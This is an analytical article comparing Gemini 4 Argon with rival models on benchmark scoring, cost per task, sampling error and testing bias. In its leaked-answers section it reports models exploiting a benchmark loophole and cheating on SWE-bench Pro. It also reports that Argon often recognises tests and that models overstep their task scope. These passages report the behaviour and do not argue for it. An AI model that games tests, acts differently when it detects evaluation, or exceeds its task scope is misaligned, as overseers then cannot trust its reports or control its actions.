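### Knowledge and guessing

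On AA-Omniscience, two models can get nearly the same score while behaving very differently. The version Artificial Analysis used in September had 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as business, health, law and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right, and a model that always declines gets zero.

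Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. A rate of 15 per cent means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 15 per cent instead of admitting that it didn't know. It does not mean that 15 per cent of all the model's answers are wrong.

Argon answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 15 per cent of the rest, or 7.5 per cent of all the questions. Subtracting 7.5 from 50 gives 42.5, and Artificial Analysis reports a score of 42.

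Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 37 per cent that it answered wrongly, was 51 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to about 19 per cent of all the questions. Subtracting that from 63 gives a score of about 44. The reported score is 43 because the published percentages are rounded.

| Of every 100 questions | Argon | Astra |
|---|---|---|
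| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 19 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 42.5 | 18 |
| Reported score | 42 | 43 |

Astra answered more questions correctly than Argon, but it also guessed more often. About 87 per cent of Argon's definite answers were right, compared with 77 per cent of Astra's. GPT-6.1 Sol's results were similar to Astra's, with a hallucination rate of 54 per cent and a score of 42. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model with at least 45 points on the Intelligence Index.

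The near-tie depends on the rule that a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Someone settling a bet may not mind an occasional error and would prefer Astra, which gets 13 more questions right in every 100. For a pharmacist checking a dose, a wrong answer could be far worse than no answer. If each error counted five times as much as a right answer, Argon would score about 12 and Astra about −31. The two models tie when an error counts about 1.14 times as much as a right answer, so even a slight preference for caution favours Argon.

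Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index uses two measures from the test instead of the net score. The share of right answers has a weight of 10 per cent, and the share of the remaining questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer has a weight of 5 per cent. Argon gets 5 points for right answers and 4.25 for avoiding wrong ones, or 9.25 in all. Astra gets 6.3 and 2.45, or 8.75. This is the half-point Argon gained on the test, even though its net score was one point lower than Astra's.

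Argon avoided false answers partly by giving up some right ones. Its share of right answers was five percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Pichai said Argon was an improvement in every respect. If he meant over Google's earlier models, this result is an exception. A user who asks Argon an obscure question is less likely to get a false answer, but will often get no answer.

### Cost per task

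If several models are about equally good, price may decide which one a customer buys. Argon's standard price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Google launched it at half that. Like other providers, Google also charges less for cached input (text it has already processed in a recent request), and Argon's discount is 95 per cent.

Prices per token can mislead, because one model may use far more tokens than another for the same work. Artificial Analysis therefore calculates each model's average cost per task in its index. For each test, it adds up the cost of the input, the reasoning and the answers, and divides by the number of tasks. It then weights the tests as it does for the main score.

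At the launch price, Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26. Argon used about 62,000 output tokens per task to Astra's 27,000, so its lower cost per task came entirely from cheaper tokens. Output accounted for only $0.62 of the $1.99. Most of the rest was input, because an agent that takes many steps has to keep rereading its instructions, its files and the record of its earlier steps.

If the discount ended after 30 November as planned, Argon has since cost $3.98 per task, 22 per cent more than Astra at its September price. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would have paid $19,900 for Argon during the promotion, compared with $39,800 at full price and $32,600 for Astra.

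| Model | Intelligence Index, September | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | $7.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, launch price | 53 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard price | 53 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | about $0.74 |

Argon compares better with the Claude models. Even at the standard price, it costs a third less per task than Opus 5.5 and about half as much as Fable 5.1, which had the same score. Opus 5.5 also costs $4 and $20 per million tokens, so once the discount ends, Argon's advantage over it comes from using fewer tokens. Over the whole index, Argon produced 110 million output tokens and Opus 260 million. Sonnet 5.5 has low token prices but used about 193,000 output tokens per task, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Sonnet 5.5」発表、一部でOpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」上回る* (2026),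 and it cost more than Opus.

Argon's price is hardest for Google to justify against GPT-6.1 Sol. Argon scored one point higher on the index but cost 2.7 times as much per task during the promotion. At its standard price, it costs more than five times as much.

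## The case that Argon is weaker in use than in tests

A low price per task is little help to a customer who has to repeat the task. Some doubters accepted that Argon's test scores were good but said it did less well on their own work.

A model can do well in tests and less well in use because an automatic check covers only what someone thought to check. For example, a check can confirm that a hotel's online booking form refuses a departure date before the arrival date and sends the right details to the hotel. It probably won't catch a price in pale grey on a white background, or a confirm button right beside the one that clears the form. The developer who asked for the form would see both faults at once. Engineers also have to understand and maintain a change long after it has passed its checks, and few benchmarks measure how easy that is.

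### What Google's employees told Bloomberg

Bloomberg reported on employees' scepticism on 30 September, the day Google announced Argon. Schoon (2026) summarised the report the next morning in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, writing that the model's performance in real work "doesn't always line up" with its benchmark scores. That is a limited complaint, and Argon could still be good at most coding. The employees' main example was user interface design, where automatic checks miss a lot.

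At that point hardly anyone outside Google could use the model, so Google's employees knew more about it than any outside critic. But complaints from unnamed staff can show that a problem exists, not how common it is. Some engineers at a company of Google's size will dislike any new tool, and they are more likely than satisfied colleagues to talk to a reporter. The staff who complained may also have used earlier versions than the one customers got two weeks later.

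Two insiders went further and suspected that Google had tuned Argon for benchmarks. Tuning to published questions can't explain all of its good results, since Argon also came first on office tasks that Zapier and Artificial Analysis keep private. But a company doesn't need to see the questions to train a model heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain and neglect other kinds. The model would then do well on private tests but could still disappoint an engineer who wanted a well-designed page.

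Google denied that Argon underperforms at coding, but three weeks later Pichai told Kantrowitz that there was "clear feedback" about the "pockets" where it had to do better. Both statements can be true, because a model can be weak at a few kinds of coding and strong overall. Still, Pichai conceded most of what the employees had said about coding. He didn't say which pockets he meant or who had sent the feedback.

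### Google's own Android test

Google itself published more damaging evidence than the employees' complaints. Its Android Bench ranks models by how well they write software for Android phones, and version 2.0 has 30 long tasks, such as moving a whole app to a new architecture or building a module from scratch. Argon passed only 21.3 per cent of them (about six), according to Pplware's *Próprio teste da Google arrasou o novo Gemini 4 Argon no Android*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 40 per cent (about twelve), closely followed by Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 29.3 per cent (about nine).

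Argon's completion rate was much higher, at 81.8 per cent, and almost the same as Sol's 82.8. Pplware concluded that Argon failed at the final validation, when the software had to do what the task required. This kind of failure wastes developers' time because the app looks finished and someone has to discover that it doesn't work, whereas an agent that stops halfway has obviously failed.

A full run of the test cost $267.70 with Argon, $99.50 with Sol and $1,574.90 with Sonnet. Per task passed, Argon cost 3.7 times as much as Sol and a little under a third as much as Sonnet.

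Google had no reason to make its own flagship look bad, and earlier Gemini models had led the same ranking at the start of the year. But each model ran in its own maker's coding software (Antigravity for Argon, Claude Code for Sonnet and Codex for Sol), so some of Argon's poor result may be due to Antigravity. Developers who use Argon and Antigravity together still get that poor result.

Pplware also took the scores as support for the reports of trouble in real work, and wrote that synthetic scores rarely reflect such work. But Android Bench is also a benchmark. Its results and those of Surge AI's software-design test, where Argon scored a third as high as Sonnet, suggest that the gap is partly between kinds of test, not only between tests and real work. Argon did well on most of the tests Google advertised and badly on some that were closer to the long jobs developers and other professionals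 do.

### Reviewers and customers

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that Argon was a substantial advance for Google but that he was not tempted to use it over Sol, Astra, Opus or Fable. He said this in one sentence of a long review of Google's safety documents and gave no examples there of tasks that Argon had done poorly. He also thought Argon clearly stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially every way and praised its lower rate of hallucinations.

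Mowshowitz also accused Google of some spin in its safety report, which compares Argon sometimes with 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. He thought Google had picked whichever model made Argon look better, most clearly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

He noted two practical limits that may not show up in benchmark scores. According to Google's model card, the short document that describes Argon, the model can occasionally slow down or time out, and its knowledge ends in March 2026. If a programming library changed in June, Argon may write code for the old version unless it looks up the new one. This matters more to a working developer than to a tester whose tasks come with all the necessary information.

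Nolen Jonker was more enthusiastic. *Gemini 4 Argon is the first model that made me seriously consider* opens with the cost of paying for several AI services at once, and the step Jonker was considering was cancelling his Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions. Someone paying for several services might drop a rival because Argon is good enough to replace it, even if it isn't better. Mowshowitz seems to have wanted more, since someone who already uses four good models has little reason to change his habits for a fifth that is only about as good. Both reactions are what one would expect if Argon had roughly caught up with its rivals.

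GitLab (2026), which sells software for managing programming projects and offers Argon to its customers, published favourable test results. Argon completed 93.3 per cent of GitLab's software-engineering tasks and resolved 73.3 per cent, meaning its changes passed the tests. So in about one task in five, Argon apparently finished but got it wrong. It failed in the same way on Android Bench, but much more often.

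Argon also recovered well when a tool failed or timed out, finishing 93.8 per cent of those runs. GitLab said the model was especially good at tasks that start out loosely defined, which doesn't fit Surge AI's results, and recommended it when finishing correctly matters more than finishing fast. However, GitLab ranked Argon only against other Gemini models. It found Argon was the best one it had, but gave no scores for Claude or GPT models, so its customers couldn't tell whether to choose Argon over Opus.

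A simpler explanation for the difference between tests and use may be that most people's work is too easy to need Argon. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker* advised most Gemini users to keep to lighter models and save Argon for jobs those models would struggle with. In its example, an ordinary Gemini model can summarise three health insurance policies, but Argon might be better at working out how different combinations of medical bills would change the total yearly cost. The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of Argon on such a job, but it points out that users can't easily tell in advance which of their questions need the larger model.

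### Google's coding figures

Google's main evidence that Argon is useful in daily work comes from its own engineers. Internal teams submitted over 35 per cent more agent-written code after they began using Argon, and rollbacks fell by nearly a third, according to *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise* (Financial Express, 2026). These figures suggest that Argon let engineers delegate more work without losing quality.

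How good the result is depends on whether Google measured the number of rollbacks or the share of submissions that engineers rolled back. The table shows the difference for a team that used to submit 1,000 agent-written changes a month and roll back 30 of them. It uses 35 per cent for "over 35 per cent" and a third for "nearly a third".

| | Before Argon | If the number of rollbacks fell by a third | If the share fell by a third |
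|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Rollbacks | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Share rolled back | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The risk that a change goes wrong has halved in one case and fallen by a third in the other, where the team still has nearly as many failures to deal with as before.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate Argon's effect from everything else that changed. Google may have improved Antigravity in the same weeks, managers may have urged staff to hand more work to agents, or engineers may have split their work into smaller submissions. If engineers wrote fewer changes themselves, the rise in agent-written code could also overstate the rise in total output. Rollbacks are also hard to judge so soon, because some faults come to light only weeks after a change, and Argon's changes were recent.

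A control group would remove most of these doubts. Google could give Argon to a random half of its teams and leave the others on the previous model for the same period. If submissions rose by 35 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, Argon would account for a rise of only about 12.5 per cent. This experiment would compare Argon only with an older Google model, so Google would have to give Astra and Opus to other groups of teams to learn whether its engineers would do better with them.

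The figures also don't contradict what employees told Bloomberg. If an engineer asks Argon for a settings page, dislikes three versions and then writes it by hand, this adds nothing to the counts of agent-written code or rollbacks. An ugly page that works probably won't be rolled back either. Google's engineers could therefore submit more code with fewer serious faults while some of them remained unhappy with Argon's interface design.

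Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google had seen a "steep point of inflection" when it gave Argon to its developers. An inflection is a change in the direction or speed of a trend, and two percentages can't show one. If agent-written submissions had already been growing by 30 per cent a month, a rise of 35 per cent would be only slightly more than Google should have expected without Argon.

One of Google's case studies, *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), describes the work in more detail. The model ran unattended for 11 hours on Google's free software for building agents. The codebase has about 205,000 lines in nearly 800 files, and nearly 17,000 automated tests. Argon had to find what made the code slow, which is hard because a delay in one file often starts in another.

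The Google team kept two of Argon's optimisations and rejected four in review. With those two, the program prepared long sessions about 40 per cent faster and loaded 21 per cent faster from a cold start. Weale and colleagues rightly point out that engineers learn little about how a model handles existing code from the usual demonstrations, in which it builds a new app in an empty folder. Their own example is good evidence that Argon can do valuable work overnight, though much still depended on human reviewers. Nobody can tell whether two accepted proposals out of six is a good rate without a run by another model on the same code.

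At the end of October, Google introduced a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which outperformed Argon in internal tests. Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims and was more than twice as successful at writing secure code, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). Argon's success rate on the secure code tests must therefore have been below 50 per cent. Argon had shared first place on CWE-bench, but that benchmark tests repairing known flaws rather than writing secure new code.

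Carbon also went beyond the scope of its task 26 per cent less often. Help Net Security reported that alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with its instructions fell by almost 80 per cent when Carbon worked on code with Google's teams. These reductions are hard to interpret without the original rates, because a fall from 50 alerts to 10 and a fall from five to one are both 80 per cent. Google also had an interest in making its newest model look like a large improvement. Even so, engineers meet these faults in daily work, and the figures indicate that Google saw room to reduce them.

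By late November, Google's engineers had other models to choose from. In Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, Antigravity head Varun Mohan called Gemini 4 Neon the "everyday workhorse" and assigned the hardest reasoning to Carbon and fast execution to Hydrogen, with no role for Argon. If Google's engineers moved to the newer models that quickly, the company may never learn whether the gains it reported for Argon would have lasted.

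### Almost 25 trillion tokens

Kantrowitz said Argon had "processed" the tokens in Pichai's figure for the first 72 hours, so the total probably includes both input and output.

Token totals are a poor guide to the number of users because some kinds of work use far more tokens than others. A short question and its answer might take 500 tokens. An agent that starts a programming job by reading 50,000 tokens of code, adds 5,000 at each step and rereads everything each time reads 1.95 million tokens over 20 steps, the equivalent of 3,900 short questions. The total of 25 trillion tokens could represent about 13 million such jobs or 50 billion short questions, and a single large company can run thousands of agent jobs in a night.

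A high token count isn't evidence of quality either. Argon wrote more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra in Artificial Analysis' tests, so the same amount of work adds more to its total. If Argon delivers an app that doesn't work and the developer tells it to start again, Google counts the tokens from both attempts. The launch discount probably also raised the total, because it gave customers a reason to run large jobs before the price doubled.

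The comparison with Gemini 3.0 also does not account for any growth in customers' total use of tokens. Since Google released that model in November 2025, companies have handed much more work to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. If total use had also tripled by October 2026, Argon's share of it at launch would have been the same as Gemini 3.0's.

The number is still some evidence of quality. Google offered Argon only to paying customers, so most of those tokens came from people and companies that thought the model was worth paying to try. Google was also short of capacity to serve it, so customers may have wanted more than they got. Repeat use would be better evidence. If the customers who tried Argon in its first three days kept giving it the same work after the discount ended, instead of moving to Sol or Opus, that would suggest they were satisfied.

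## How the tests were run and how wide the gaps are

All three views of Argon depend on differences between scores, and many of those differences are only a few percentage points. A gap that small may reflect a difference between the models, but it may also come from how each company ran the test, or from luck.

### Who measured which score

Google measured Argon's score in ten of the 19 rows of its October table, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The other nine presumably came from outside organisations, such as Vals AI.

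Google has usually relied on scores published by others for competitors' models. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation*, the methods document for an earlier model called Gemini 3 Deep Think, took rivals' scores from their makers' own reports unless it noted otherwise. It used results at maximum reasoning effort where these existed and the best available results otherwise. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the equivalent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, used Google's own runs of its models on Humanity's Last Exam, but took scores for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 from the test owner's leaderboard.

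One row of a table can therefore combine results from three testers, as seems to have happened with DeepSWE. Google calculated Argon's 77.9 per cent itself, using the model's highest thinking level and the mini-SWE-agent harness, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which cites Google's methodology page for Argon. Datacurve, the startup that owns the test, published Astra's 74.1 per cent.

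Opus 5.5's score of 74.2 per cent probably came from Anthropic rather than Datacurve. Datacurve runs each model through all 113 tasks four times, and no whole number of successes in 452 attempts rounds to 74.2 per cent. Five runs can produce that score, and Anthropic used five runs for other Claude models, according to LLM Reference.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Argon trailed Opus 5.5 by nine points in Google's October table but by 2.5 points when Artificial Analysis tested both models. Nearly all of the change came from Opus, which scored 6.8 points lower in Artificial Analysis's test, while Argon scored 0.3 lower. The Opus figure in Google's table appears to be Anthropic's own, so Google made Argon look further behind by mixing sources.

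Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64 per cent on the same test, still well ahead of Argon.

A lab that runs Terminal-Bench itself makes many choices about the setup. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a reference page on an earlier version, lists the ones Anthropic made for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 89 tasks, maximum effort and a budget of one million tokens per task. A task could use up to three times the computing resources the benchmark specified before the system cut it off. OpenAI used a specialised harness for its own model, so a direct comparison is inexact, according to the page. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reports every score for a pair of model and harness, because the harness can make a large difference.

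Artificial Analysis removes most of this variation by testing every model in the same way. It runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Conditions still differ slightly, because each reasoning model may write as much as its maker allows. For Argon, the testers also used a new Google feature that pauses long responses and resumes them in later calls, which let it reason for up to a million tokens without timing out. An unsuitable set-up is therefore unlikely to explain Argon's score of 57 per cent.

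### Where mixed sources help Argon

On DeepSWE, Argon's highest setting may have been compared with Astra's second highest. Datacurve's score for Astra is from a setting called Extra High, while Artificial Analysis tested Astra at max. LLM Reference chose the best result Datacurve had published for Astra, so it is unclear whether Datacurve had also tried max. The setting can make a large difference on this test. In July, one of Anthropic's models scored 57.7 per cent at low effort and 68.8 per cent at maximum, although the step from the second-highest setting to the highest probably accounted for only a small part of those 11 points.

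RiemannBench is a clearer case, because Surge AI's own scores for Astra and Opus 5.5 are about ten points higher than those in Google's table, and either would beat Argon's score. Argon might gain as much in Surge's set-up, but for now its win in mathematics depends on Google's lower scores for its rivals.

### Sampling error

Even a fair test has a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally hard tasks would give slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

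On a test of 100 tasks, Argon's 77.9 per cent would have a standard error of √(0.779 × 0.221/100), or 4.1 points, and Opus 5.5's 74.2 per cent would have a standard error of 4.4 points. The standard error of the difference would be √(4.1² + 4.4²), or about 6.0 points.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* draws its 113 tasks from software projects in five programming languages. With 113 tasks, the formula gives standard errors of 3.9 and 4.1 points for the two models' scores, and the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. Argon's lead of 3.7 points is about two-thirds of that, and two equally good models would finish at least that far apart about half the time. Researchers usually want a lead of about two standard errors, or 11 points here, before they rule out luck.

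This calculation treats each score as the result of a single run, but Datacurve runs every model four times on each task. Counting all 452 attempts as separate tasks would reduce the standard error of the difference to 2.8 points. That figure is too low because repeating a task provides less information than trying a new one. A model may fail all four attempts because it can't navigate a particular program, or pass all four because the task is easy for it.

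Repeated runs reduce only the error that comes from luck on individual attempts. With k runs, the standard error of one score is √((B + W/k)/n), where B is the variance from some tasks being harder for the model than others, W is the variance from luck on each attempt, and B + W = p(1 − p). If B and W were equal, four runs would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.7 to about 4.5 points. Argon's lead is less than two standard errors even if the standard error is 2.8 points.

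The margins on DeepSWE's leaderboard are easy to misread for the same reason. In June, DeepSWE listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 37 per cent, plus or minus 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes these margins as run-to-run intervals, which indicate how much the score would change if the same model tried the same tasks again. The score could change by much more on a new set of 113 tasks.

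Comparing the models task by task can reduce the error further, because both are tested on the same tasks. If a set happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. Only the tasks on which the models' results differ help show which is better.

In a single run, Argon's 77.9 per cent would be 88 tasks out of 113. If a rival solved 84, and 78 of those were tasks Argon also solved, Argon would have solved ten tasks that the rival failed, and the rival six that Argon failed. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, instead of the 5.7 you get by treating the two scores as independent. A ten-to-six split would still be weak evidence that Argon is better, because 16 tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads 23 per cent of the time.

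The best possible split for Argon would be four to nil, meaning it solved every task the rival solved and four more. A fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in 16, so even this split wouldn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Averages over several runs could reveal a smaller difference, but calculating that requires both models' results on every task.

### Which of Argon's leads survive

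The formula can also be used to find how many tasks a test would need for a given lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table shows this number for seven of Argon's wins, with scores in per cent. The calculation assumes one attempt per task and independent results. It somewhat overstates the number for tests that give partial credit, because their scores vary less from task to task.

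| Test | Argon | Nearest rival | Lead | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 71.6 | Astra, 71.0 | 0.6 | about 44,000 |
| Vals Index | 68.9 | Sonnet 5.5, 67.0 | 1.9 | about 4,800 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9 | Opus 5.5, 74.2 | 3.7 | about 1,000 |
| RiemannBench | 76.0 | Astra, 72.0 | 4.0 | about 920 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 78 | Sonnet 5.5, 71 | 7 | about 300 |
| GraphWalks, longest texts | 84.2 | Astra, 71.8 | 12.4 | about 85 |
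| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6 | Fable 5.1, 6.7 | 12.9 | about 50 |

DeepSWE has about a ninth of the tasks needed to confirm Argon's lead, and RiemannBench is much smaller, with what appear to be 25 problems. Argon's wins on these two tests are not good evidence that it is better than its rivals. Its lead on Chartography is too small for any realistic test to confirm.

AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks, more than twice as many as needed to distinguish Argon from Sonnet 5.5. Argon leads Sonnet 5.5 by 2.9 standard errors and Astra by nearly four. Artificial Analysis measured all three models on private tasks, so this is the best-supported of Argon's wins.

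Argon's leads on GraphWalks and Harvey's legal tasks are so large that tests of modest size would confirm them. Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's benchmark has 120 tasks. If the one in Google's table is a similar size, chance can't plausibly explain Argon's lead on it, though a difference in set-up still could.

On the Vals Index, it would take about 520 tasks to confirm Argon's lead over OpenAI's Astra, and roughly nine times as many to confirm its lead over Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. The index weights its sectors unequally, which raises both numbers somewhat. Vals AI's ranking is therefore better evidence that Argon had passed Astra in professional work than that it had passed Sonnet 5.5.

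Argon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 36 points lower than Astra's. The test had 6,000 questions in September, and the standard error of that difference is little more than one point, so the gap is too large to be luck. Astra's 13-point lead in correct answers is just as reliable.

Chance may also explain some of Argon's losses. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the standard error of the gap between Argon and Opus 5.5 could be as high as 8.6 points, which makes their 2.5-point difference close to a tie. Argon's 10.4-point loss to Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, is between 1.3 and 2.2 standard errors, depending on how much running each task three times reduced the noise. On Google's own Android Bench, which has just 30 tasks, Sonnet 5.5's lead is about 1.6 standard errors if each task counts once, so Argon's poor result is weaker evidence against it than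 it first appears. Chance is unlikely to explain Argon's loss on Surge AI's software-design test, where Sonnet 5.5 led by more than four standard errors on 60 tasks.

Google chose the tests in its own table, so its small leads are less convincing together than they would be if someone had fixed the list in advance. With a fixed list, a model no better than its rivals would be unlikely to come first on many separate tests.

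DeepSWE used to separate models better. When Datacurve launched it in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70 per cent and led its nearest competitor by 16 points, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. That lead is about 2.5 standard errors on 113 tasks. Within a few months, a new generation of models had scored so close together near the top that the test lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

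### Harnesses, leaked answers and faulty graders

Adding questions to a test reduces sampling error but not biases in how the test is run or marked. Several results from 2026 show that these biases can be as large as the gaps between the leading models.

A model often does better in its own maker's harness. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests models with questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent. These gains of 4.5 and 3.3 points are about as large as Argon's lead on DeepSWE. Scale ranked five entries joint second, with scores from 31.2 to 40.8.

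At an AI Engineer conference, one evaluator said that a lab disliked its result on his team's test, so it ran the test again and published a much higher score. The lab had used compaction, a feature of its own service that condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can keep going. The evaluators had not used compaction for any model.

Companies can also try several harnesses and publish the best result. According to LLM Reference, Alibaba's Qwen team did this openly on DeepSWE, running its models in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and reporting the higher score. The higher of two scores is on average too high, because it is more likely to have been raised by chance.

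Leaked answers are another source of error. If a task's solution is on the internet, a model may have learned it in training or look it up during the test. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 for this reason. Remembering both solutions could add 2.7 points to a model's score on the original 74 tasks, which is more than the final gap between Opus 5.5 and Argon.

DeepSWE's makers tried to prevent leaks by writing the tasks from scratch instead of adapting changes that programmers had already published, as Shi (2026) explains in *DeepSWE*. The models also work without internet access. Older coding tests are more exposed. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve had caught Claude Opus exploiting a loophole in one of them, SWE-bench Pro. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reviewers judged that two models had cheated in more than 12 per cent of the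 attempts they examined on that test.

Automatic checks may also reject a correct solution because a file has an unexpected name, or accept an incorrect solution. Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, some with unclear instructions and others with unreliable checks. An earlier revision had fixed 28 of 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated checks.

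Such repairs can change scores substantially. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28 per cent on DeepSWE in May and 37 per cent in June at the same effort setting. Between the two dates, Datacurve changed how it ran and graded the tasks but kept the tasks themselves. The new procedure is the most likely reason for the nine-point rise, which is more than twice Argon's lead over Opus 5.5.

When work can't be checked automatically, testers often use another AI model as the judge, which may favor work that resembles its own. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this bias on AA-Briefcase by assigning each decision to one of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and splitting the decisions evenly among them.

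### What would settle it

One independent tester would have to run Argon, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the same harness and publish the results for every task, with error bars. If two models got different results on about one task in seven, as in the example above, roughly 400 tasks would be enough to confirm a lead of 3.7 points. Without a task-by-task comparison, the tester would need about 1,000 tasks.

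A common harness may not suit every model. Meta warns in its methods document that its set-up may not show other companies' models at their best. The tester could deal with this by running each model a second time in its maker's harness. Those scores would compare the products that customers buy, while the common-harness scores would still compare the models themselves.

The models would also need equal budgets, which are hard to define. Terminal-Bench gives every agent eight hours per task, but Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used only 6.5 billion. An equal token limit would probably hurt Argon, which uses more tokens than Astra does. An equal spending limit would have favoured Argon during the launch discount. Using settings with the same name doesn't make budgets equal either, because each harness has its own definition of "max". The fairest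 solution may be to publish each model's score at several levels of spending, so that customers can look up the level they would pay for.

Finally, the questions would have to stay secret from the companies. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way to do this. The test runs inside a sealed part of Google's cloud, where Google can't read the questions and the tester can't copy the model. Secrecy would prevent a company from training on the answers, but it would not stop a model from recognising a test, which Mowshowitz says Argon does much more often than earlier Gemini models.

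## Which models count as the latest, and how long the lead lasted

Kantrowitz said that Argon beat the "latest public models" from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether he was right depends partly on which models count as "latest" and "public", and even a better test would have to include those models.

### What Google's table left out

A company's "latest model" can mean its current flagship or its newest release. Google's table fits the first meaning, since it compared Argon with Astra and Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring models that OpenAI and Anthropic then offered to the public. If "latest" means newest, the table left out two models that customers could already use, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

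OpenAI released its flagship, Astra, in early September and Anthropic released its own, Opus 5.5, on 22 September, according to Kiến Thức's *Google ra mắt Gemini 4 Carbon*. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. Sol also seems to have come out after Astra. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in September, its list of leading models did not include Sol, whose later score of 52 would have put it third.

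Sonnet 5.5 was the more awkward omission for Google. Anthropic doesn't present it as its best model, but it beat Google's flagship, Argon, on both the September Intelligence Index and Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0. It was also Argon's closest rival on the Vals Index.

Adding Sonnet 5.5 to the table could have lowered Argon's total of 13 wins but not raised it. Argon would probably have lost few, if any, of its wins in knowledge work, because it was well ahead of Sonnet 5.5 on Zapier's private office tasks and Surge AI's spreadsheet test.

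Sol matters more for its price than its rank, since it nearly matched Argon on the Intelligence Index at well under half the cost per task. Readers of the launch coverage could easily have missed the difference in cost. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported the one-point gap to Sol but compared Argon's cost per task only with Astra's, which made Argon look like the cheap option.

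### Public models and restricted ones

Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected users, so a claim about public models doesn't cover them. Argon could have beaten every model Anthropic sold to the public while Anthropic still had a stronger one.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon eight days after the interview came out, so Pichai almost certainly knew about it when he met Kantrowitz. That may be one reason he made no great claims for Argon, though he didn't say so.

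Argon was restricted for its first two weeks, but Google was already comparing it with models on sale. Argon was also on sale by the time of the interview, so Kantrowitz's comparison was fairer in this respect than Google's original one.

Google announced Carbon the same way on 28 October, and only some of the cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program could use it at first, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Kiến Thức pointed out that announcing early lets Google take first place in the rankings before most people can try the model.

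### Carbon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Carbon entered version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index in first place with a score of 59, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Astra. It had the best score on four of the index's nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Argon had never led the index, so Carbon was the first Gemini 4 model to lead it.

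Google released Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its Ultra plan on 10 November. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier the same day. Within days, Fable 5.2 held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, with its two highest effort settings first and second, and Carbon was fourth. Carbon had led for 13 days, but apparently never while the public could buy it.

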